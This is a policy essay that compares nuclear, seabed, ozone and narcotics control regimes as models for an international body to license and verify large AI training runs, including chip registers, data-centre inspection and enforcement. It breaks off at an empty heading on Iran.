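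Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), explains why a monopoly would make inspection easier. If only the proposed international authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would have proof of a violation without having to work out what the plant was for. A treaty could similarly reserve the largest training runs for an international laboratory, but a large data centre elsewhere would be weaker evidence of a violation, since it might only be serving customers.

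The report based its line between safe and dangerous activities partly on the hope that "denaturing" nuclear material, by mixing in isotopes that make it hard to use in a bomb, would allow more activities to count as safe. The public took this as a stronger safeguard than it was, and the government had to publish a clarification, which Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces. Baruch wanted the Authority to re-examine the line constantly as science advanced, and compute thresholds need the same constant re-examination.

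Baruch went beyond the committee's proposals by calling for swift punishment that no state could veto. It would apply to all violators, including anyone who ran a dangerous project without a licence. The UN Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block enforcement, and Baruch wanted to end that power only for atomic energy. Delegates applauded him but in private called the idea "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. His speech proposed no voting rule for ordinary licences.

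The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal five days later. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that the proposal would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs only once an adequate control system was working, while Gromyko wanted the ban first.

Gromyko rejected the American plan outright on 24 July 1946. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, stresses that the Authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States clearly had the majority, which was a fair description of the UN at the time. In December the commission endorsed the plan's main points by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect, and the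 Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a less strict voting rule. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was behind and had little reason to freeze its own efforts while the United States kept its bombs. China could make a similar objection to any AI treaty that takes effect while American developers are ahead.

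### How the Seabed Authority approves exploration

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, where nodules contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Its powers come from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and a 1994 agreement that rewrote much of the convention's section on mining. It has more than 170 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

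A company needs a member state's sponsorship before it can apply to explore. The sponsor must be either the company's state of nationality or a state that effectively controls it, and must have laws and administrative measures to keep the company within the rules. If the state has taken reasonable measures, it isn't liable for damage the company causes.

The application then goes to the 41-member Legal and Technical Commission, which checks the company's finances, technical ability and plans against requirements in the Convention and the Authority's regulations. The Commission may base its recommendation only on the grounds in the Convention, so it can't recommend rejecting a sound application just because its members oppose mining.

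The Council of 36 states makes the final decision, and the 1994 agreement strongly favours the applicant at this stage. Under the text in the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, the Council must approve a plan that the Commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's four chambers. Large consumers of the metals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, and exporters each form a chamber with four seats. Developing countries from the Council's other two groups form the fourth chamber.

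If every member votes, rejecting a plan takes 24 votes, including at least three of the four in each small chamber. A plan would therefore pass even if only two investor states supported it and the other 34 members opposed it. The Council also can't block a plan by delaying, because approval is normally automatic after 60 days. If the Commission doesn't recommend the plan, the Council may still approve it, but only with two-thirds in favour and no majority against in any chamber.

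For AI, such a rule would make it hard for rivals to vote down a training run for commercial reasons. It would also make the experts' mistakes very hard to correct. If the United States and China sat in a four-seat chamber of leading AI states, they could together stop all other countries from rejecting a run the experts had recommended.

The International Seabed Authority has limited power after it approves a plan. An exploration contract lasts 15 years, and the Authority can terminate it only if the company ignores a binding ruling or, despite warnings, commits serious, persistent and wilful violations. An AI developer whose model unexpectedly learned to break into networks might have committed no violation. The Council's power to issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend operations, suits AI better because it depends on the threat of serious harm to the marine environment, not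 on the company's fault.

All this covers exploration. The Authority has spent years negotiating rules for commercial mining and hasn't finished. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause. The 1994 agreement has a clause for delays in adopting the rules. If a member asks for them on behalf of a company that intends to apply, the Council has two years to adopt them. After that, it must "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application even without the rules. Governments disagree about whether the Council could still refuse. Nauru invoked the clause in 2021, and the Council missed the deadline in July 2023.

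### American permits outside the Authority

The Metals Company, the Canadian business behind Nauru's request, holds exploration contracts with the Authority through two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining. RNZ (2025) reported that the company had planned to apply to the Authority for a mining permit in June 2025 but turned to a US regulator instead.

The United States never joined the Convention, although the 1994 changes were largely meant to satisfy it and other industrial countries. A 1980 American law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license US companies to explore and mine in international waters. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes the law as an interim framework from when states were still negotiating the Convention. President Trump ordered faster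 permits in April 2025, and in January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial recovery in a single application.

The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, up from 25,000 in its first mining application. The two existing contracts already cover part of that area. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, applications outside the Authority's system also cover about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for its own future mining arm.

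As of early December 2026, NOAA had issued no commercial permit. It expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the combined application (Reuters, in Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). It had earlier aimed for the end of October (PJ Media, *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track*, 2026). Certification only moves the application into environmental review. NOAA must then publish a draft impact statement, take comments, finish the statement and decide on the permit (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*).

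The company expects to have its permits by the end of March 2027. NOAA's promise is less definite. Erik Noble, a senior official at the agency, told an industry conference that NOAA would issue its first commercial permit within 12 months, according to van Dyke in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

NOAA has already certified an apparently separate exploration application from the same subsidiary. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that the agency had withheld the documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) gives their side). The leases near American Samoa that Washington auctioned in November are a different matter because they lie in US waters, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells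 first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026).

The Authority has struggled to respond. In July 2025 its Council opened an inquiry into whether the company's subsidiaries were still meeting their obligations. In June 2026 the subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, arguing that the inquiry was unfair, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) reports that a month later the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions clearly. Greenpeace points out that the judges neither found that the Authority had violated NORI's rights nor ordered it to extend the contract.

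On 20 July the Council nevertheless approved a five-year extension for NORI, on the Commission's recommendation (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Several governments insisted that the extension had no bearing on the inquiry. NORI therefore keeps its exclusive rights against other members' companies while its parent asks the United States for permission to mine some of the same seabed. An AI treaty could close this gap by requiring, as a condition of any licence, that the whole corporate group train only within the system.

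The Authority's members have some leverage over a miner with an American permit, because the Convention forbids them to recognise rights to minerals that anyone takes outside its rules. PJ Media notes that the company is looking at overseas plants to process its nodules, and Greenpeace notes that it relies on Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore contractor, for its technology. If the governments of those countries enforced the rule, an American permit would be worth much less. No commercial mining has begun anywhere, so it is still unknown whether they will.

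### Exemptions for methyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has a better record with a powerful user. Methyl bromide kills pests in soil, and strawberry and tomato growers depended on it. Article 2H of the Protocol ended its production and consumption in developed countries from 1 January 2005, except for amounts that the parties "decide to permit" for critical uses. ("Consumption" here means production plus imports minus exports.)

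Only a grower's government could nominate a use, and each nomination usually covered a single year. The government had to show that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market, that no technically and economically feasible alternative existed, and that stocks couldn't meet the need. It also had to show that it was working on substitutes. A technical committee reviewed the nomination and recommended a quantity. The parties then decided at their annual meeting, normally by consensus, though their rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote.

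The United States requested a methyl bromide exemption for 2005 equal to about 39% of its 1991 consumption of 25,528 tonnes. Governments failed to agree at their 2003 meeting in Nairobi, so they held an extraordinary meeting in Montreal the following March. There they approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States, or 35%, of which at most 7,659 tonnes could come from new production or imports. This was about two-thirds of the total they exempted for all countries at that meeting. They added about 600 tonnes to the American exemption later that year, then approved smaller and smaller amounts.

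| Year of use | Approved for the United States (tonnes) | Share of 1991 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13% |
| 2013 | 562 | 2.2% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

The United States sought no critical-use exemption for any later year. Governments could bargain because they could compromise on the number of tonnes. They could also compromise on FLOP, though a company might have no use for half a training run. It probably also helped that the treaty's ban applied unless governments decided otherwise, so the country that wanted the chemical had to persuade the others.

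The Protocol exempts one large use, the fumigation of traded goods against foreign pests, so states do not need the parties' permission for it. This use remained at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide while critical uses dwindled. An uncapped exemption for military or safety research could similarly end up covering most AI training.

### The American court ruling

The exemptions also led to a lawsuit over how far an international body's decisions bind an American regulator. After the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule allowing the 8,942 tonnes, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that the EPA had allowed too much new production because the parties' decisions required growers to use existing stocks first.

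In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim. Congress had allowed exemptions "consistent with" the Protocol, but the judges held that federal courts could not enforce the parties' later decisions as law. They regarded those decisions as political commitments, which other governments could pursue through diplomacy. The judges warned that if these decisions automatically became American law, Congress would have delegated lawmaking to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional questions.

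The United States still had obligations to other countries after the ruling, and the figures in the table suggest that it kept taking the process seriously. But compliance became cheaper each year because growers were finding substitutes, whereas an AI developer's interest in a larger run is more likely to increase.

A refusal by an AI licensing body would have the same weakness in an American court unless Congress gave it legal force. Congress could do this by making any national training licence void without the body's approval. The court left room for Congress to act but didn't settle how far Congress can commit the country to decisions that foreigners have yet to make.

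### Estimates for narcotic drugs

The International Narcotics Control Board handles paperwork for thousands of tonnes of drugs such as morphine, but it does not approve individual sales. Its 13 members serve as experts, not as government delegates. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which has more than 180 parties, each government sends the Board a yearly estimate of how much of each drug it needs for medicine and science and how much it will hold in stock.

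The Board can ask for more information before it confirms an estimate. It can change an estimate only with the government's consent, but if the two disagree, it may publish its own figure. The convention requires eight members for a quorum and sets no special majority for these decisions.

Under Article 12, the Board also sets an estimate for any state that doesn't send one, as far as possible and in cooperation with the government where practicable, so that state is still subject to the limits. The Board also requests estimates from states outside the convention, a practice that goes back to a 1931 treaty.

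The limits work through trade. If a country has an estimate of 100 kilograms of morphine and has already imported 90, an exporting member may authorise only 10 more until the country files a higher estimate. For each shipment, the importer's government issues a certificate and the exporter's government issues an authorisation, so the Board can compare two sets of records. If exports to a country exceed its estimate, the Board can notify the exporting states, which must then stop further shipments for the year unless the country raises its estimate or the drugs are essential for treating the sick.

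A similar board for AI could ask each state to estimate its advanced chips and planned training. If a state sent no estimate, the board would make one from trade data, and members that export chips would have to respect it. Because chips last for years, unlike morphine, which patients use up, the board would have to limit the total stock as well as new deliveries.

Estimates can also preserve an unfair distribution. In its report for 2015, the Narcotics Board found that countries with 17% of the world's population used 92% of the morphine. Low estimates are only part of the reason; poverty, a shortage of trained doctors and fear of addiction also contribute. But a board that set AI allowances from past use would give almost all of them to the United States and China.

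### What carries over to training runs

The four systems differ most in what they count, what happens by default, and whether the leading state takes part.

| System | What the body counts | Default | Leading state | Effect in national law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (proposed) | Uranium, thorium and plants | Unlicensed activity is a violation | The United States proposed it, the Soviet Union refused | National agencies would have been subordinate |
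| Seabed exploration | Areas of seabed | A recommended plan passes after about 60 days | The United States is outside | Sponsors must regulate their companies |
| Methyl bromide | Tonnes | The ban applies | The United States took part | US courts won't enforce the parties' decisions |
| Narcotics | Kilograms | The Board sets missing estimates | The United States takes part | Members control imports and exports |

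Computation can be counted, as tonnes of a chemical can, but the amount needed for a given ability can fall over time. A tonne of methyl bromide did the same damage in 2016 as in 2005. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a FLOP quota that shrank to 1% over 11 years would still permit training equivalent to about 1,800 times the original quota. The annual review of exemptions would therefore suit AI training better than a fixed schedule of cuts.

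Automatic approval suits seabed exploration because an exploration vessel does limited harm while governments debate. It would be reckless for the largest AI training runs, because the resulting models can be copied within hours. The methyl bromide rule, which bans use unless governments grant an exemption, is a safer default. But governments with frontier developers would probably insist on a two-thirds vote for exemptions, so that no single rival could block them.

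National law matters for each of these bodies, and the seabed regime has the strongest link to it. The Convention makes the Seabed Disputes Chamber's decisions enforceable in member states like judgments of their highest courts. The chamber also lets companies bring complaints, as NORI did, while the MIRI draft for AI gives them no such route. Copying both features would make licensing decisions more reliable and protect applicants from unfair ones. Neither feature helps if the leading state stays out. The seabed regime is the clearest example, because it has more than 170 members and one non-member has still set up a rival permit office.

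The methyl bromide system is probably the best starting point for AI, with the narcotics rule on missing estimates added to cover states that don't report. But governments already wanted to use less methyl bromide and to limit narcotics to medicine. The United States accepted yearly cuts in methyl bromide, a pesticide with a growing number of substitutes. No one has yet persuaded a great power to submit its most valuable technology to a yearly vote, though the Baruch Plan was the nearest attempt.

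## Inspection of data centres and chips

The Narcotics Board can compare what one country exported with what another imported. A training run leaves no matching record abroad, so an AI body would need other ways to find out where the large chip clusters are, whether a declared run matches what the chips did, and whether anyone is training in secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement's political feasibility may depend on whether states can check these things.

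*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that a model came from the run the developer described and that it has the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, they must account for all the time on known chips and look for unknown data centres. The plan covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

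### Finding the chips

A chip register would number each advanced chip and track it from the factory to a data centre. Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms by readiness in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and thinks a register needs engineering work but no new research. Analysts can already use customs data to spot suspicious trade routes.

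Software can also check roughly where a chip is, though not what it is computing. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers, costing less than $1 million over several years, would be enough.

A register that started now would miss the chips companies already own. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owner but had located the buildings for only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill fifty clusters the size of the imagined one.

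Satellites are good at finding large data centres, because their large cooling equipment is conspicuous. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need, and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt threshold rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide larger ones if it worked hard to conceal them.

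The smallest cluster that inspectors must be able to find depends on the treaty's threshold. A run of $C$ FLOP that lasts $t$ seconds, on chips that each perform $s$ operations a second at a fraction $u$ of full speed, needs this many chips:

$$n = \frac{C}{s\,u\,t}$$

A training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take about 320,000 chips, assuming the same chip speed, efficiency and 90-day duration as the imagined run. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take about 3,200, and one of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, about 320. Satellites would work well for checking compliance with the highest limit but would be nearly useless for the lowest.

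Even so, most proposals focus on monitoring known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that seven include on-site inspectors and six include satellite surveillance. Two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, list no method for finding hidden facilities.

### Checking a declared run

Suppose inspectors visit the data centre used for the imagined run of $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. They count twenty thousand chips, compare the serial numbers with the register, and read the electricity meter. At about one kilowatt per chip, the chips should use about 43,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days. A much higher reading would suggest that the company has undeclared chips. A matching reading shows that the chips were in use, but not which computations they ran.

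Software can guess what kind of work a data centre is doing from patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though only where the operator cooperated. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms if training is rare. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs, a program that misclassified 5% of each kind would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs.

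Logs would allow a much closer check. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved weights, and check whether they arrive at the next saved version. If 50 of the log's 1,000 intervals are false, re-running 60 gives a chance of about $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or 95%, of including at least one false interval. This would take 6% of the original computation, which about 3,500 chips could do in a month.

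Neither side would trust the other's chips for this work, so Baker and colleagues want states to build small clusters that both can guard. Chips running the same program can also give slightly different results, so inspectors need a reliable way to tell these differences from a false record. According to Ansari, nobody has a system that can do this at the scale of frontier training.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors could attach network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. Baker and colleagues think some versions of these devices could be fitted to existing chips but still need development.

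Counters inside the chips would be more exact. The H100 already has some that record operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to stop an owner from falsifying the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them. If work began in January 2027, the counters would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

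Ansari argues that the chips would not have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering left evidence, as it does with the seals that IAEA inspectors put on nuclear equipment. A government with a good laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. Ansari considers a weakness introduced at the factory a more serious danger.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and an engineer who knows about a secret run can report it however well hidden the data centre is. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are.

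### What works now

The table combines Ansari's ratings with the views of Baker and colleagues on sensors and staff.

| Layer | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Trade records | Where exporters sent chips | Usable now |
| Chip register and location checks | Who holds new chips, and roughly where | Needs engineering |
| Satellites and power data | Large sites | Usable now, but can't reliably identify training |
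| Site visits | Chips, meters and staff on the day | Usable now |
| Logs and re-running | Whether the declared run produced the model | Research |
| Taps and sensors outside the chips | Whether the chips did other work | Research |
| Counters and checks inside the chips | How many operations, and for what | Research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever the staff know | Nearly ready, with uncertain results |

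Ansari's main finding is that a worldwide treaty would depend most on the least mature verification methods. Of six mechanisms for verifying a developer's claims, Ansari rates only physical inspection as ready, but the most demanding inspections, designed to catch a company actively deceiving inspectors, are not yet feasible. These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further along.

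Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites. They expect that inspectors with permanent access, cameras and existing tools could prevent violations there, because a site that inspectors can't verify can be switched off. That fallback would work, but it would also cut off the data centre's customers, and a government would resist doing that over an unclear meter reading.

### Which nuclear tools transfer

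The IAEA has decades of experience in combining imperfect evidence. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the tools the agency uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent to each, for both model development and computing power. She judged how complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start.

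Many of the 24 tools rely on measuring nuclear material, which has no counterpart in a data centre. Krawec discusses three that don't need radiation detectors:

- **A database of public information** rates high. The IAEA's version collects news, company announcements and scientific articles twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's consent.
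- **Voluntary reporting** rates medium. States already send the IAEA extra trade data, and AI companies publish some test results, but they can stop whenever they like.
- **An inventory of equipment** rates low. Nuclear sites must list all their material, and data centres could list their chips, servers and cooling systems in confidence.

These ratings reflect how easy each measure would be to start, not how much it would prove. The inventory rates low because no international body can demand one, although a company could probably compile its own from purchase records. A treaty that created a body with that power would remove the main obstacle. The public database is easy to build and proves little because it contains only information that is already public.

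Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing what states report with what inspectors measure and what outsiders publish. An AI body could start making such comparisons with the imperfect tools in the table. To go undetected, a false inventory would have to match the chip maker's sales records, the power bill and the satellite images.

### Two levels of nuclear access

Inspectors need a legal right to enter a site as well as tools. In nuclear safeguards, states have granted that right in two steps.

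Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the declaration through visits, cameras and automatic measuring equipment. If the agency finds a discrepancy, it first asks the state to explain. It can then repeat the measurements or request more access than it normally has, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes.

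Routine inspections under these agreements concentrated on declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones they had been visiting. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol, meant to provide assurance about undeclared activities as well.

| | Comprehensive agreement | What the Additional Protocol adds |
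|---|---|---|
| The state declares | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Related research, uranium mines, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment |
| Inspectors can visit | Mainly declared sites | Any building on a nuclear site, other declared locations, and further places to take environmental samples |
| Possible AI version | Declared clusters above a set size | Other buildings at the site, chip factories, and suspected undeclared clusters |

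The IAEA must usually give 24 hours' notice of these extra visits, or two hours' notice during certain inspections of declared sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The Protocol, as reproduced in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, bars the IAEA from using them to check everything "mechanistically or systematically". Depending on the place, the IAEA can select sites to check for undeclared material, or ask for access to resolve a question about a declaration. The state can ask for managed access, which lets inspectors see what they need while the state protects its secrets.

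States can choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol, but it binds those that do. The IAEA counted 141 states with one in force in March 2023. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the most worrying states can therefore decline the most intrusive inspections. An AI treaty could avoid this weakness by including both levels of access from the start. That would make it harder to get states to sign, but a state that refused the inspections would also forgo any chips or votes that came with the treaty.

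### Inspections on demand

Article IX of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state must allow it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, needs to give only 12 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country.

The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop an inspection. To do so, it must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and three-quarters of all its members (31) must vote to stop it. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected can't take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them abstain or vote against stopping it. If an AI treaty used the same rule,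 two powerful states could not block an inspection by themselves, as they could under the consensus rule in the MIRI draft.

Under managed access, the accused state must let inspectors establish the facts, but it may shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the convention. An annex allows it to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose rooms at random. If the state doesn't give full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. The final report describes how well it cooperated.

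Most of this would work in a data centre, but logging off the computers would hide the activity that inspectors need to check. Inspectors would need limited information about what the machines are doing, such as confirmation that saved weights match an earlier log, without seeing the weights themselves. They would also need faster access. The annex lets the state wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives before admitting inspectors to the site, and a company can delete or move digital records in much less time.

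In July 2025, OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no member had requested such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. No public report up to early December 2026 mentions a first request. In March 2026, France and other states used a milder procedure, asking the Council to obtain clarification from another member, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In late November, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using chemical agents in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, but did not ask for a challenge inspection.

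The OPCW explains that governments designed the procedure for a different political environment and have since preferred missions tailored to each case, including in Syria and Britain. Governments probably also avoid it because an accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, faces a counter-accusation, and gives its rival a victory if inspectors find nothing. OPCW staff can't start an investigation themselves, as the Director-General's *Opening Statement* (2025) reminded members, so one begins only if a government takes those risks.

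A procedure that nobody has used may still deter violations, because a government can't be sure its rivals will never use it. But preparations for it tend to lapse. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies for the team. An AI body could prevent some of this by inspecting a few sites chosen at random each year. No government would have to accuse another, and the inspectors would get practice.

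### Chips compared with uranium

Al Ramiah and colleagues call the IAEA's layered system a "vital role model" for overseeing AI. The comparison works well for tracking equipment but much less well for checking how it is used. Enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce, have few civilian uses and give off radiation, and a swab from a wall can reveal that someone enriched uranium there years ago. Companies use millions of AI chips for ordinary business, and a chip used in a forbidden training run last month looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

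Model weights are also harder to contain than nuclear material. If a state diverts eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, inspectors can find that it is missing from the original site. Weights can be copied without removing the original, so inspectors who arrive after a forbidden training run has finished can delete the weights they find but will not know whether other copies exist.

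Inspectors therefore have to catch the run while it is under way. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, but a delay that long would take up a third of the imagined run. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the RAND paper, thinks some dangerous steps in AI could conceivably take hours or even seconds, though others may take months. He suggests in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that AI systems might eventually help with auditing at that speed, but nobody knows which risks this would work for.

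The best reply to these objections, which also underlies Belfield's chip agreement, is that very few companies can make the chips, whereas uranium comes from mines in many countries. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states could follow each new chip from these companies to a monitored data centre, or halt production if they had to.

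This argument supports registering new chips soon more strongly than it supports relying on the register forever. The register doesn't locate chips already in use, and it depends on the industry remaining concentrated. Ansari estimates that China's chip industry and new ways of training across scattered sites could erode that advantage by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. Secure counters might not be ready until then, so a treaty that waited for them could lose its power to require them.

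### Intrusion under each mandate

A body that only publishes information can work mostly from outside the data centre, but one that enforces a ban needs access almost everywhere.

| Mandate | What the body must confirm | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing information | Declarations are plausible | Chip and power records, satellite images |
| Consultation | The run did not start early | The same, plus power readings or a visit near the start date |
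| Certifying states | The national regulator catches violations | The regulator's files and a few joint site visits |
| Licensing runs | The run matches its licence | Regular visits, logs and re-running |
| Capping or banning runs | Nobody is carrying out a larger run anywhere | A full chip register, continuous monitoring of large sites, and short-notice visits to undeclared ones |

The first three mandates could begin with tools that already exist or need only engineering work. A licensing body could begin soon if it accepted some uncertainty, since a company that lied would have to keep its staff, power bills and chip purchases all consistent with the lie. The tools are not yet good enough to enforce a low cap, because inspectors can't reliably find clusters of a few hundred chips.

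The wording of a rule also affects how much inspectors have to see. To check a limit on total FLOP, they can count chips and operations without reading code. To check that a developer used only approved methods, as the MIRI draft requires, they have to read the code, which is often the company's most valuable secret. A company might therefore prefer a FLOP limit to a licence with conditions on its methods. A government with secret military data centres could well prefer the licence, because inspectors would visit only the sites where companies had applied to train.

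## Refusal, sanctions and withdrawal

A government can turn inspectors away from a data centre to hide a training run. It can also ignore a decision, for example by letting a company train after the body has refused it a licence, or leave the treaty. The body has no police, so the outcome depends on how other states respond. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear treaties.

### How a nuclear violation reaches the Security Council

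IAEA inspectors report to the agency's director general, who reports to a 35-state Board of Governors. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can act if the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, even without proof that the state is building a bomb. An AI treaty should copy this rule. Otherwise a state could benefit from turning inspectors away, since they would never see the evidence against it.

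Under the agency's Statute, the Board "shall report" any non-compliance it finds to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. But the Board has discretion over what counts as non-compliance and can delay the report, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains.

The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but only with at least nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Any of those five can veto sanctions against itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement.

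The IAEA can cut off its own technical help and suspend a state's membership rights, but any serious penalty has to come from the UN Security Council or individual governments. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, slightly overstates this by writing that the IAEA itself does not punish violators.

The UN Security Council veto is a severe problem for AI, because the United States and China both hold one. If a body copied the nuclear procedure of referring violations to the Council, the United States could block any penalty for an illegal run by an American company. The procedure would work only against a state that has neither a veto nor a protector with one, and few such states could carry out a frontier training run.

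### North Korea's two withdrawals

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon, where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. Article X of the treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, and the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. On 11 June, a day before the notice ran out, North Korea suspended the withdrawal during talks with the United States.

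A 1994 deal froze North Korea's plutonium production, but it collapsed in 2002 and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It claimed that only one day of its 1993 withdrawal notice was left to run, so the withdrawal would take effect the next day. The IAEA Board reported it to the UN Security Council again in February. The Council imposed no economic sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. Many members of the treaty still don't recognise the withdrawal, and North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

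An AI treaty could prevent a one-day exit by requiring a state that cancels its withdrawal notice to serve the full notice period if it tries to leave again. It could also specify that leaving doesn't excuse earlier violations. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed this principle for the NPT and encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve the right to take it back from a state that leaves. Chip exporters could write a similar condition into their contracts, though recovering a hundred thousand chips from an unwilling government would be difficult.

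### Iran since June 2025

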